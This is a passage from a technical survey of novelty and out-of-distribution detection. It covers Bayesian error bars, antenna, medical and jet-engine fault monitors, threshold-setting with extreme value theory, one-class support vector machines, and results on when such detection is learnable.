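Williams and colleagues suggested letting the noise variance change with the input, since an isolated data point provides little evidence that the noise around it is small. Estimating this variance is difficult because a flexible model passes close to its training points, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. Bishop and Qazaz noted in 1996 that maximum likelihood can systematically underestimate the noise, and proposed an approximate Bayesian method instead.

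Local basis functions, such as Gaussian bumps, cause a more serious failure. Far from all their centres, every entry in φ(x) is close to zero, so the weight variance φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x) is too, leaving only the noise term. The error bar is therefore narrowest where the model has no information. Kramer and colleagues' confidence intervals had a similar weakness.

The prior explains the failure. Williams and colleagues showed that the weight variance returns to its prior value at any input whose output has no prior correlation with the outputs at the training points. This is reassuring if the prior value is large. But a model with a few bumps outputs values near zero far from their centres, whatever its weights are, so its prior variance there is almost zero.

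The following figures compare two models after one training point, again with a noise variance of 0.01. The first model has narrow bumps everywhere. Its prior variance is therefore 1 at every input, and the prior correlation between outputs at inputs a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2). The second model has a single bump of width 1, centred on the training point.

| Distance from the training point | Weight variance, bumps everywhere | Weight variance, one bump |
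|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.00018 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.000001 |

Both models have the same training data and the same error bar at the training point. At a distance of 3, that point has almost no influence on the first model's prediction, while the second model gives its prediction almost no uncertainty. Adding a constant to the second model would not fix this in general, because far from the bumps the weight variance would become the uncertainty about the constant, which is small when there are plenty of data.

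Basis functions that extend across the whole range can produce narrow error bars in a gap between clusters. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to some target, using the four readings from the two-state machine (0, 1, 9 and 10) as inputs and a prior so broad that it has no influence. The weight variance is

σ² (1/4 + (x − 5)²/82),

where 5 is the mean input and 82 is the sum of squared distances from it. This gives 0.50σ² at a reading of 0.5, which is typical of idling, and 0.25σ² at a reading of 5, which the machine almost never produces. The error bar is narrowest in the middle of the gap. It does grow outside the data, reaching 2.99σ² at a reading of 20.

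That is the correct answer if the true relation is a straight line, because all four readings help determine its height in the middle. But the engineer may have chosen a line for convenience, and the machine could behave quite differently between its two states. The error bar does not account for that possibility, whereas a kernel density estimate with a suitable width would flag the reading.

### Weight uncertainty in modern networks

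Modern networks have far more weights than these models, so Bayesian inference usually requires rough approximations. For a long time, it was unclear whether poor error bars on novel inputs were due to these approximations or to the Bayesian approach itself. Christian Henning and colleagues investigated this in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021). As a network's hidden layers become infinitely wide, the network becomes a Gaussian process, for which regression error bars can be calculated exactly.

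A Gaussian process's covariance function specifies how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are correlated before training. In the table above, the first model's error bar widened because its correlation faded with distance. Henning and colleagues found that common network architectures lead to covariance functions whose uncertainty does not reflect the distribution of the training inputs. They also studied networks of ordinary size, using a slow sampling method that approximates the posterior more closely than the usual shortcuts, and found behaviour consistent with this. Their results do not rule out good novelty detection by a Bayesian network, but it requires a suitable prior as well as accurate inference.

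A follow-up, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), argues that there may be a trade-off between detecting novel inputs and generalising well. A prior under which outputs at distant inputs are unrelated gives wide error bars far from the training data, but it prevents the network from using what it has learned in one region to make predictions in another.

Bayesian methods can still improve on a single network. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared five Bayesian novelty scores with four that do not use weight uncertainty. They trained classifiers on 5,000 or fewer images, either handwritten digits or small photographs, and the Bayesian scores outperformed their ordinary counterparts. This is compatible with the findings of Henning and colleagues, because averaging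 over many plausible networks can improve a score without making it follow the input density, and weight uncertainty should matter most when training data are scarce.

Researchers often use OOD detection to test estimates of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data could remove. Paplhám and colleagues object that many of these estimates are designed instead to measure what they call regret, the amount by which the model's expected error at an input exceeds that of the best possible predictor. For squared error, the regret at x is (y(x) − m(x))², which p(x) multiplies in Bishop's first integral. A network that extrapolates correctly to a new region has no regret there, although the inputs are novel, and one that is too simple for its task can have high regret on familiar inputs.

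Measuring regret requires the true probability of each label, which the study approximated using images that many people had labelled. It compared fourteen methods. On one set of small photographs, the ranking by regret was largely unlike the ranking by out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and both rankings were stable across random seeds. Across the tests, some methods ranked at the top by one criterion and at the bottom by another. A good result on an OOD benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an error bar tracks the network's own error.

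Bishop wanted to know whether a network's output was reliable, a question closer to regret than to whether an input belongs to a distribution. But the regret score of Paplhám and colleagues is averaged over the ordinary distribution of inputs, so inputs with small p(x) have almost no weight. A method could rank first on that score and still give a narrow error bar for a flow pattern absent from the training data.

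## Models of normality in antennas, clinics and jet engines, 1993–2014

Recordings of machine faults are scarce, and there are too many possible faults to record them all. In the 1990s, several groups therefore built statistical models of normal behaviour and treated whatever did not fit as a possible fault or disease. They applied these models to antennas, brain recordings, mammograms and jet engines, and they all had to decide how poor a fit justified an alarm.

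### Antenna faults without fault data

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California tracks planetary spacecraft with large dish antennas, and can lose their data when the motors that point a dish fail. Its engineers could introduce faults into a 34-metre antenna to see what the sensors recorded, but operational demands ruled this out for the 70-metre antennas. In *Failure Monitoring in Dynamic Systems*, Smyth and Mellstrom (1993) therefore looked for a method that could work with normal data alone.

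Every four seconds, they computed three features from the current in the antenna's motor. One was the standard deviation. The other two were the coefficients φ₁ and φ₂ of an autoregressive model, which predicts each reading from the two before it:

xₜ = φ₁xₜ₋₁ + φ₂xₜ₋₂ + noise.

They fitted a Gaussian density to the features from normal operation and another to those from one known fault. They then added an "unknown" state with a uniform density, which needs limits. If the statistics of the current do not change over time, the two coefficients must lie inside a triangle with an area of 4. The standard deviation was about 20 millivolts in normal operation, and from experience, they expected no fault to raise it above one volt. The density of the unknown state was therefore 1/4 per volt throughout the allowed region.

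The result depends on the assumed range, as it does with Bishop's constant density. Smyth and Mellstrom acknowledged that the choice of range could never be purely objective, and that moving its limits trades missed faults against false alarms.

They trained the model on data from one day and tested it on about half an hour of data from another, then swapped the days. The training data included only one of the four faults in the test. The model assigned the other three, including an unplanned intermittent failure of a position sensor, to the unknown state. On one of the days, it also raised at least two short alarms while the antenna was supposedly normal. The sensor data suggested that these were real disturbances that nobody had noticed during the recording.

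### Smyth's hybrid monitor

This model had to describe the density of each known state, and a neural network trained only to separate those states might separate them more accurately. But Smyth explained in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1993) that such a network can't detect novelty on its own, because it is a discriminative model, which estimates P(class | x) directly and assumes that the list of classes is complete. A generative model estimates the density of inputs within each class and then applies Bayes' rule, so it can also show that an input has a low density under every class. However, it has more to estimate and usually performs poorly when there are many features and little data.

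Smyth combined the two, an idea he credited to R. P. Lippmann. For a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, he trained a network with eight hidden units to distinguish four states using twelve features. The states were normal operation, a failed tachometer (the sensor that measures motor speed), a noisy tachometer, and a short circuit in an amplifier. A Gaussian mixture with ten components estimated the density of all the training data together, using only the two features that seemed most sensitive to changes in the system.

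A fifth state stood for everything else, with a uniform density between fixed limits. Bayes' rule gives its probability in the same way as in Bishop's method, and the four known states share what is left:

P(state i | x) = P_network(i | x) × (1 − P(unknown | x)).

If the network gives a failed tachometer a probability of 0.95, but the probability of the unknown state is 0.9, the final probability of a failed tachometer is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095.

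The designer has to supply the density of the unknown state and its prior probability. Smyth suggested making an unknown failure at least as probable as any known one. He saw the need for a prior density as the method's main weakness, but thought choosing a density threshold directly was also problematic.

The monitor also took account of time by using a hidden Markov model, which assumes that engineers cannot observe the antenna's state directly and that the state tends to persist from one window to the next. If a state continues into the next window with probability a, it lasts 1/(1 − a) windows on average. Smyth assumed that unknown disturbances started about every 20 minutes and lasted ten seconds, or two and a half windows, so a was 0.6 for that state.

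The unknown state therefore becomes probable only after repeated evidence. Suppose the system starts in normal operation, the known faults are left out, and the features in one window are 20 times as probable under the unknown state as under normal operation. That window raises the probability of the unknown state to only 6%. A second such window raises it to 46%, and a third to 88%. Smyth's monitor also waited for the next five windows, or 20 seconds, before settling on an estimate.

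### Alarms during normal operation

In the main test, Smyth's team introduced two 15-minute faults, one after 15 minutes and the other after 45. The network on its own gave noisy estimates that could have caused many false alarms. The hybrid monitor was much steadier, which Smyth attributed to the Markov model. But between the eighth and tenth minutes, before the first fault, the hybrid monitor assigned some data to the unknown state.

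These looked like false alarms until someone inspected the original sensor data and found large transients of unknown origin. Without the density model, the monitor also reported a problem then, but it classified the disturbance as a known fault, which would have led a technician to look for the wrong thing. The density model alone detected unknown states about as well as the hybrid, but was significantly worse at distinguishing the known states.

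Smyth also left known faults out of the network's training and presented them later, and the monitor assigned all of them to the unknown state. These results were encouraging, but the tests favoured the monitor in some ways. It assumed that known faults occurred about once an hour and lasted an hour, which suited a test with faults present half the time. Inspecting the data behind an alarm can confirm the alarm, but it doesn't reveal disturbances that the monitor missed. The monitor would not have recognised a fault as new if it changed only the ten features outside the density model.

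JPL planned to install the monitor at its new antennas, starting in late 1994. It would warn operators and select unusual data to record, so that engineers could look for the cause later. Smyth hoped eventually to split the unknown state automatically into new, separate faults.

### Seizures and mammograms

A designer who uses a Gaussian mixture for novelty detection normally has to choose both the number of Gaussians and a threshold. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, reduced the number of arbitrary choices by using the same threshold to build the model and to judge new inputs. Their mixture grows during training, and the threshold then defines the boundary of normality.

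A simplified version for the machine with two states might use Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of three standard deviations. The first reading, 0, starts a Gaussian, and the reading of 1 is close enough to join it. The reading of 9 is too far away, so it starts a second Gaussian, which the reading of 10 joins. A later reading of 5 is at least four standard deviations from each centre, so the detector flags it.

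Roberts and Tarassenko used a mixture model to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording. A clinic can apply this method to a patient without first recording that patient's seizures, as long as the normal training data contains no unnoticed ones. However, seizures can change the signal's strength so much that its variance is enough to detect them. Detecting them with a mixture model is therefore weak evidence that the extra complexity helps.

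Tarassenko, Hayton and colleagues (1995) studied mammograms because screening involved so much work. In *Novelty detection for the identification of masses in mammograms*, they reported that the United Kingdom produced three million mammograms a year and that no automated system yet met the need to highlight suspicious areas. They proposed a detector that would mark structures resembling a mass and leave the diagnosis to a radiologist, and tested it on a standard database.

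In this role, a false alarm only makes the radiologist look again at an image they would examine anyway. But if the detector wrongly marked an area in 1% of the mammograms, radiologists would have to check 30,000 unnecessary marks a year. A detector that marks every unusual area may also mark harmless variation, because a model of normal tissue does not indicate which departures from it are dangerous.

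### Jet engines

Manufacturers had a financial reason to monitor engines. In *The use of novelty detection techniques for monitoring high-integrity plant*, King, King and colleagues describe contracts under which the supplier guarantees a level of operation and pays for repairs. Such a supplier saves money by finding a problem before it becomes a failure.

In *Novelty detection in jet engines*, Tarassenko, Nairac and colleagues called the input density p(x) the best statistical description of normality. They analysed vibration spectra, which show how strongly an engine vibrates at each frequency. The spectra came from pass-off tests, which an engine must pass before delivery. They aimed to model normal spectra with Gaussian mixtures and Parzen windows. One advantage they saw in novelty detection was that it could identify faults nobody had seen before.

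Nairac, Townsend and colleagues developed a related system at Oxford and Rolls-Royce that scored how unusual the shape of an engine's vibration signature was. It learned normality only from normal examples. The shape can be unusual even when the overall level of vibration is ordinary. Suppose the vibration at three frequencies normally has strengths of about 6, 3 and 1. An engine with strengths of 4, 5 and 1 has a different balance between the frequencies, but a limit on the total would not flag it because the total is still 10.

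The choice of normal engines affects what such a system will flag. New engines on a test bed do not show how vibration changes over years of service, so a model built only from them might treat ordinary wear as novel. Including worn engines would reduce those alarms but might also make the model accept the early signs of a fault. (Later work on engine vibration by Hayton, Schölkopf and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Novelty Detection Applied to Jet Engine Vibration Spectra*, replaced the density with a support vector machine.)

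### Reconstruction and prediction errors

A detector can also learn what normal data look like without estimating a density. In 1995, Nathalie Japkowicz, Catherine Myers and Mark Gluck trained an autoencoder on examples from one class and flagged inputs that it reconstructed badly. They tried the method on helicopter gearboxes, DNA sequences and sonar echoes.

A narrow hidden layer prevents the autoencoder from copying every input. But an autoencoder with linear units has the same weakness as Kohonen's novelty filter, because it can perfectly reconstruct some inputs far larger than any in the training data. In *Automatic assessment of scintmammographic images using a novelty filter*, Costa and Moura (1995) used Kohonen's filter to look for breast tumours in images made with a radioactive tracer.

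In *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks* (2002), Hawkins, He and colleagues proposed detecting outliers with a type of autoencoder that they believed no one had proposed for this purpose before. Their network has three hidden layers, with three units in the middle one. Each of these units applies a steep staircase function with four levels, so almost every input produces one of only 4³ = 64 codes, and therefore one of at most 64 reconstructions. The outlier score is the average squared difference between the input's features and the reconstruction. Unlike the linear network's error, this score must become large for an input far from all the reconstructions.

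The researchers tested the method on network connections from a 1999 data-mining contest. Attacks made up 80% of the original data, too many to count as outliers, so the researchers kept only connections with a successful login. That left 703,066 connections, including 3,377 attacks. They trained a separate network for each of five types of service, using the duration of each connection and the number of bytes sent each way.

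The best result was for web traffic, where the 1% of connections with the highest scores included all 2,211 attacks. The false-alarm rate was only about 0.6%, but because attacks were rare, 61% of the flagged connections were still normal. The attacks were also very alike. The middle layer gave 2,202 of them the same code, which it gave to only 31 normal connections. Detecting such similar attacks is weak evidence that the method would find others.

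In a second test, on breast cancer records, Hawkins and colleagues kept only one in six of the malignant cases, leaving 39 alongside 444 benign ones. Of the 40 highest-scoring records, 30 were malignant. The researchers did not compare the method with a simpler one on either data set. The training data for web traffic included 22 unlabelled attacks, so that test was outlier detection in a contaminated sample. A network trained only on normal traffic might give attacks higher scores, since it would not have learned to reconstruct any.

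For measurements over time, an engineer can train a network to predict the next reading and use the prediction error as the novelty score. Engine temperatures of 300 and 600 degrees may both be common, but a jump from one to the other within a second is not. The prediction error would reveal this jump, which the density of single readings would miss. Slow drift is harder to detect this way. If the temperature rises by a hundredth of a degree every second and the network predicts from recent readings, each prediction can be almost correct even after the temperature has become abnormal.

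### What a density threshold means

All these detectors need a threshold, and a threshold on p(x) is hard to interpret because a density is not a probability. A detector with a threshold of 0.0001 will not necessarily flag one normal reading in 10,000. The following figures give the actual false-alarm rate when normal readings consist of independent Gaussian variables, each with a standard deviation of 1.

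| Variables | Normal readings with a density below 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 10 | practically all |

The density at the centre falls as variables are added, from 0.4 with one variable to 0.0001 with ten, because the same total probability covers a larger space. An engineer who adds a few sensors and keeps the old threshold could therefore flag almost everything.

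A limit in standard deviations is easier to interpret for a single Gaussian variable. About 27 in 10,000 normal readings lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. A monitor that takes a reading every four seconds, as the antenna monitors did, takes 21,600 a day and would therefore raise about 58 false alarms daily. With two variables and a limit at a Mahalanobis distance of three, 1.1% of normal readings lie beyond the limit, which would cause about 240 false alarms a day.

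### Thresholds from extreme value theory

In 1999, Stephen Roberts proposed setting the limit with extreme value theory, which describes the largest or smallest of many readings. He applied it to epileptic seizures and hand tremor, among other problems. The idea is to allow for the number of readings that the monitor will take. If F(D) is the probability that one normal reading lies within a distance D of the mean, the probability that all of m independent readings do is

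F(D)ᵐ.

Setting this to 0.95 gives the distance that at least one of m normal readings will exceed only 5% of the time. The limits for one Gaussian variable are as follows:

| Number of readings, m | Limit in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 3.47 |
| 1,000 | 4.05 |
| 10,000 | 4.56 |

The limit rises with m for the same reason that Grubbs's limit rises with the size of the sample. When m is large, the distribution of the largest distance approaches a standard form, the Gumbel distribution:

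P(largest distance < D) ≈ exp(−e^(−(D − a)/b)),

where a and b depend on m. Roberts used this to turn a distance into a probability. For a Gaussian mixture, he measured the Mahalanobis distance from the nearest Gaussian and applied the formula to that.

With a limit of 4.72 standard deviations, a monitor taking 21,600 independent readings a day would raise a false alarm on only one day in twenty, but it would also miss more faults. If a fault moves the average reading to four standard deviations above normal without changing the spread, a three-sigma limit catches 84% of the faulty readings, while a limit of 4.72 catches 24%. That may be enough if the fault persists, since the monitor would probably flag one of the next few readings, but it could miss a brief disturbance entirely.

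David Clifton and colleagues corrected a problem with this method in 2011. Roberts's formula treats the distance as if it came from one variable, but normal readings lie farther from the centre when there are more variables. The one-variable limit for a hundred readings is 3.47. If the readings have two variables, at least one of a hundred normal readings will exceed that limit about 21% of the time instead of 5%. With twelve variables, 44% of all normal readings exceed it. Measuring the distance from the nearest Gaussian is also wrong when several Gaussians overlap, because the density at a point then depends on all of them.

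Clifton and colleagues instead defined the most extreme reading as the one with the lowest density under the whole model. To set the threshold by simulation, an engineer draws m readings from the fitted model, records the lowest density among them, and repeats this many times. The threshold is the density that the lowest value falls below in 5% of the repetitions. This method works for any number of variables and any arrangement of Gaussians, and it gives the threshold on p(x) a definite false-alarm rate. They also gave a formula that approximates the result without simulation.

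The engineer still has to choose m, and successive readings from a machine are rarely independent. Like Bishop's threshold, the rate also depends on the tails of the fitted model, where there are few data to check the fit.

One way to rely less on the model is to fit the tail separately. The engineer picks a high score u and looks only at the normal readings that exceed it. For most common distributions, the amount y by which they exceed it approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution when u is high enough:

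P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β). In 2014, Clifton and colleagues extended this approach to data with many variables.

It still requires extrapolation if the engineer wants a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 normal readings exceed u, β is 1, and the target is one false alarm per million normal readings. The threshold should be 9.2 above u if ξ is 0, and 26.5 above it if ξ is 0.2. With only 100 readings in the tail, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the engineer can barely distinguish the two cases from the data.

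## Learning a boundary instead of a density, and what theory can promise, 1980–2026

A detector that only decides whether to raise an alarm divides possible inputs into a region it accepts and a region it flags. It needs the density only to find the boundary between them. If it flags readings whose estimated density is below 0.0001, for example, it makes the same decision about a reading whether the estimate is 0.1 or 0.4. Since about 1980, researchers have tried to estimate the accepted region directly, which may be easier than estimating the density everywhere.

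Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, based this approach on the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem than the task requires. A normal region can also be defined for data that have no density. If a flow meter reads exactly zero for half the day, that value has a probability of one half, so no ordinary density can describe the readings, but an engineer can still include zero in the normal region.

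### Support estimation and minimum-volume sets

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it. In *Detection of Abnormal Behavior via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support* (1980), Luc Devroye and Gary Wise proposed placing a ball of radius r around every training reading and flagging any new reading outside all the balls, which means any reading more than r away from its nearest training reading. For the two-state machine with readings of 0, 1, 9 and 10, a radius of 1 gives two accepted intervals, from −1 to 2 and from 8 to 11, so the detector flags a reading of 5.

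Devroye and Wise proved that the accepted region converges to the support if the radius shrinks as data accumulate, but slowly enough that the expected number of readings in a ball keeps growing. However, the support can be too large to be useful. A Gaussian distribution has positive density everywhere, so its support is the whole line, and a perfect estimate would never flag anything. A spoiled training reading also gets its own ball, so one reading of 30 would make the detector accept everything from 29 to 31.

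A minimum-volume set is the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the distribution, say 95% of normal readings. Leaving out the rest avoids the first problem and often the second. For the two-state machine, with a standard deviation of 1 in each state, the region consists of two intervals, from −1.96 to 1.96 and from 8.04 to 11.96, with a total length of 7.8. The shortest single interval containing 95% of the readings is 13.3 long and includes the empty middle.

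Unless the density has flat stretches, the minimum-volume set is the region where the density exceeds some threshold. It therefore gives the same detector as a density threshold, but the engineer chooses the false-alarm rate instead of the density. (Volume, like density, depends on the scale of measurement.)

An analyst can estimate the set by searching a family of candidate regions for the smallest one that contains 95% of the training readings. The family must be limited, or the smallest region would consist of isolated training readings and have no volume. A low target for the false-alarm rate also leaves little data for placing the boundary. With a target of 1%, only about ten of 1,000 readings lie outside it.

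### The one-class support vector machine

In 1963 Vapnik and Aleksandr Lerner described an algorithm that characterises a set of points by separating them from the origin with a flat boundary. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that it could not handle outliers and that many data sets cannot be separated from the origin this way. They suggest that these limitations may be why the approach went unused for more than three decades. Their own method, the one-class support vector machine, removes both limitations.

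The method represents each input x by a point Φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions. The algorithm never calculates the coordinates of these points, because it needs only their dot products, which a kernel function supplies. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c),

where c sets the width. Every Φ(x) then has a length of 1, and the dot product of any two is positive, so a flat boundary can always separate the training points from the origin. An input far from all the training data has a dot product near zero with each of them, which puts it on the origin's side of the boundary.

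For n training inputs, the algorithm finds the w, ρ and ξᵢ that minimise

½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ,

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, which lies at a distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin. Keeping w short and ρ large pushes the boundary towards the data and shrinks the accepted region. A training input may fall on the wrong side by an amount ξᵢ, with a penalty that depends on ν, a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.

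The resulting detector accepts x when

Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ.

The weights αᵢ sum to 1, and each lies between 0 and 1/(νn). The training inputs with weights above zero are the support vectors, and the detector can discard the rest. For readings of 0, 1 and 2, with c = 2 and ν = 0.1, the weights are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and the accepted region runs from 0 to 2. As ν approaches 1, the upper limit pushes every weight toward 1/n, and the detector becomes a kernel density estimate with a threshold.

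Schölkopf and colleagues proved that at most a fraction ν of the training inputs fall outside the region and at least a fraction ν are support vectors. Under mild conditions, both fractions approach ν with more data. The limit on each weight also restricts the influence of a stray reading. Suppose nine training readings are 0 and one is 30. With ν = 0.1, the limit is 1, so the algorithm gives the stray reading half the total weight and keeps it inside the region. With ν = 0.3, the limit is one third, and the stray reading falls outside.

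The user must also choose the kernel width. In one of their illustrations, reducing c from 0.5 to 0.1 with ν fixed at 0.5 made the algorithm treat a few stray points as a meaningful part of the data. They left the choice of width as an open problem, which is difficult to solve without novel examples. The algorithm also makes the region small in the space of the points Φ(x), which is not the same as minimising its volume in the original input space. Régis Vert and Jean-Philippe Vert nevertheless showed in 2006 that, with a suitably shrinking Gaussian kernel, the region converges to one where the density exceeds a threshold.

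### Finding bad digits

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the method on the 2,007 test images of a US Postal Service collection of handwritten digits. Researchers knew that some of the images had wrong labels or had been cut out badly. Each image had 256 pixels, and the team added ten inputs for its label, because a clear 4 labelled as a 9 looks normal without the label. They set ν to 5%, which allowed at most 100 images to fall outside the region. Training took 36 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium II.

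They published the 20 images with the most extreme scores, and most were atypical or mislabelled, so the ranking was sensible at the top. But they did not report how many bad images it missed or compare it with a simpler method. They also searched for outliers within the training data, which did not test the detector on new inputs.

The full version of the paper, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001), includes such a test. After training on zeros alone with ν at 5%, the detector accepted 91% of new zeros and 7% of other digits. With ν at 50%, it accepted 44% of new zeros and no other digits. Both times it rejected more new zeros than ν would suggest, because ν controls the share of training inputs outside the region. Based on their theoretical analysis, the team also recommended a threshold somewhat below ρ for new data.

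### Support vector data description

Tax and Duin approached the problem with a sphere. Their support vector data description, published in 1999, finds a centre a and a radius R that minimise

R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A larger C makes it more expensive to leave training inputs outside the sphere. The squared distance of an input from the centre is

‖Φ(x) − a‖² = k(x, x) − 2a·Φ(x) + ‖a‖².

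With a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so only the dot product a·Φ(x) varies. Limiting the distance is then the same as limiting the dot product, which gives a flat boundary. If C = 1/(νn), the two methods accept the same inputs.

Tax and Duin's method and the one-class support vector machine differ when k(x, x) varies. With a linear kernel, for example, Φ(x) is x itself. If the normal readings from two sensors lie around (10, 10), Tax and Duin's method accepts a disc around that point, while the one-class support vector machine accepts everything beyond a line separating the data from the origin, including (1000, 1000).

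### Classification against a reference density

Neither method offers a way to compare two detectors without novel examples. Ingo Steinwart, Don Hush and Clint Scovel supplied one in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005). They defined an input as anomalous if the normal density p(x) is low relative to a reference density q(x), which the user chooses:

p(x) ≤ t q(x).

They then showed that finding this region is an ordinary classification problem. The engineer draws artificial examples from q and trains a classifier to separate them from the normal data, giving the normal class a total weight of 1/(1 + t) and the artificial class t/(1 + t). The best classifier chooses "normal" exactly when p(x) > t q(x), which is Bishop's rule when q is constant.

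The classifier does not have to estimate either density. Its error on held-out normal data and new artificial examples measures how well it has found the region, so an engineer can use this error to choose a kernel width. Steinwart and colleagues proved that as the error approaches its minimum, the region the classifier finds approaches the correct one.

The normal data cannot determine q, however. Suppose t is 0.5 and normal readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so p is 0.1 throughout that range. If q is spread evenly over the same range, p/q is 1 everywhere and the detector flags none of these readings. If the engineer expects faults to produce low readings and puts 90% of q between 0 and 1, the ratio there is 0.11 and the detector flags every reading below 1. Each detector is correct for its own reference density, and the engineer cannot tell from the classification error which will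 detect real faults.

With many variables, uniform artificial examples also rarely fall where the boundary should be. If the variables are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, and the artificial examples are spread evenly from −5 to 5 in each, the minimum-volume set for 95% of normal readings contains 39% of the artificial examples when there is one variable. With ten variables, it contains about one in 1,900. Vasconcelos had the same difficulty when he trained a digit reader to reject random patterns.

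### What unlabelled data add

A machine in use produces unlabelled readings, some of which may be novel. Clayton Scott and Gilles Blanchard showed in *Novelty Detection: Unlabeled Data Definitely Help* (2009) that these readings can replace the assumed reference density. If a share P of the unlabelled readings is novel, with density q(x), their overall density divided by the normal density is

(1 − P) + P q(x)/p(x).

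This ratio increases with q(x)/p(x), the optimal novelty score. An engineer can therefore train a classifier to separate known normal readings from unlabelled ones and set its threshold for the desired false-alarm rate. With enough data, the resulting detector performs as well as one designed with knowledge of both p and q.

The method can find novel inputs even where normal data are densest. Suppose normal readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault produces readings with the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. A density threshold could not flag 0 without flagging every other reading. If 5% of unlabelled readings come from the fault, the ratio of unlabelled to normal density is 1.45 at 0 and 0.95 far from it, so a classifier could learn the difference.

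The unlabelled data must include the fault often enough for the classifier to detect it. If only one reading in 100,000 came from this fault, the ratio at 0 would be 1.0001. The method also cannot prepare a detector for a fault that first occurs after training.

### What it means for novelty detection to be learnable

Researchers have since asked when any algorithm could succeed using normal data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended a 2022 conference paper on this question. Their test inputs are a mixture of normal inputs and a share P of novel ones, and in the simplest case the error is

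(1 − P) × (share of normal inputs flagged) + P × (share of novel inputs accepted).

Novelty detection is learnable for a collection of pairs of normal and novel distributions if some algorithm, trained only on normal data, can bring its expected error as close as desired to the minimum for its class of models, given enough data. The same amount of data must be enough for every pair in the collection. Ordinary classification meets a similar standard for all distributions if the class of models has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is.

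Fang and colleagues proved that novelty detection is unlearnable when the possible problems include every pair of normal and novel distributions. This holds for any class of models that can both accept and flag inputs. The difficulty arises where the two distributions overlap. For example, at an input with a normal density of 0.3 and a novel density of 0.6, accepting is the better decision only if P, the proportion of inputs that are novel, is below one third. Normal training data do not determine P or the novel density. Measuring success by AUROC removes the dependence on P, but Fang and colleagues proved a similar impossibility result for that measure.

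Ruling out overlap between normal and novel readings does not solve the problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a simple counterexample. In one case, normal readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the other, they avoid a tiny gap in that range, and every novel reading falls at a single point inside the gap. If the gap is a millionth of the range, 1,000 readings from the full range will miss it 99.9% of the time, so an algorithm can almost never tell which case it is in.

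If the algorithm accepts readings in the gap, it misses every novel input if the gap exists. The gap could be anywhere, so an algorithm that avoids this must flag nearly the whole range, including almost all normal readings when there is no gap. More data do not help, because the gap could always be smaller. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that every algorithm has an expected error of at least P(1 − P) in some case. If 10% of inputs are novel, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that accepts everything.

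### Conditions that make learning possible

Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker standard, which lets the algorithm keep collecting data until it has enough for the distribution it faces. They call this non-uniform learnability, as opposed to uniform learnability, where one sample size must be enough for every distribution in the collection. Their results depend on what the designer assumes:

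| Assumption | Sample size may vary | One sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and novel inputs do not overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap of known width separates them | Learnable | Learnable if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Learnable | Learnable if the normal region has a known maximum width |
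| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not learnable with two or more variables | Not learnable with two or more variables |
| No overlap, the normal region is convex, and normal inputs have a density | Learnable | Not learnable with two or more variables |

When a gap of known width separates normal from novel inputs, the algorithm places a ball around each training input, with the gap's width as its radius. This is Devroye and Wise's detector with a fixed radius. No novel input can lie inside a ball, so the detector flags every novel input, and its false-alarm rate falls as the balls cover more of the normal region.

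The proof also gives a sufficient sample size. Suppose the normal region is at most 10 units across and the gap is 1 unit wide. For a 95% probability of keeping the false-alarm rate below 5%, about 2,400 readings are enough with one variable, roughly 160,000 with two and over 11 million with three. These are worst-case figures, and real data may need far fewer readings, but the number needed to estimate a region can also grow rapidly as variables are added.

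Smoothness has a similar effect to a gap. If the density of novel readings is zero at every normal reading and changes by at most 0.1 per unit, at most 0.1% of novel readings lie within 0.1 of any one normal reading.

If the normal region is convex, it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so an algorithm can safely accept everything between its training inputs. This can still leave out most normal inputs. If nearly all of them lie on the edge of a disc, joining the training inputs gives a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners. The two-state machine's normal region is not convex, because an abnormal reading of 5 lies between its normal states.

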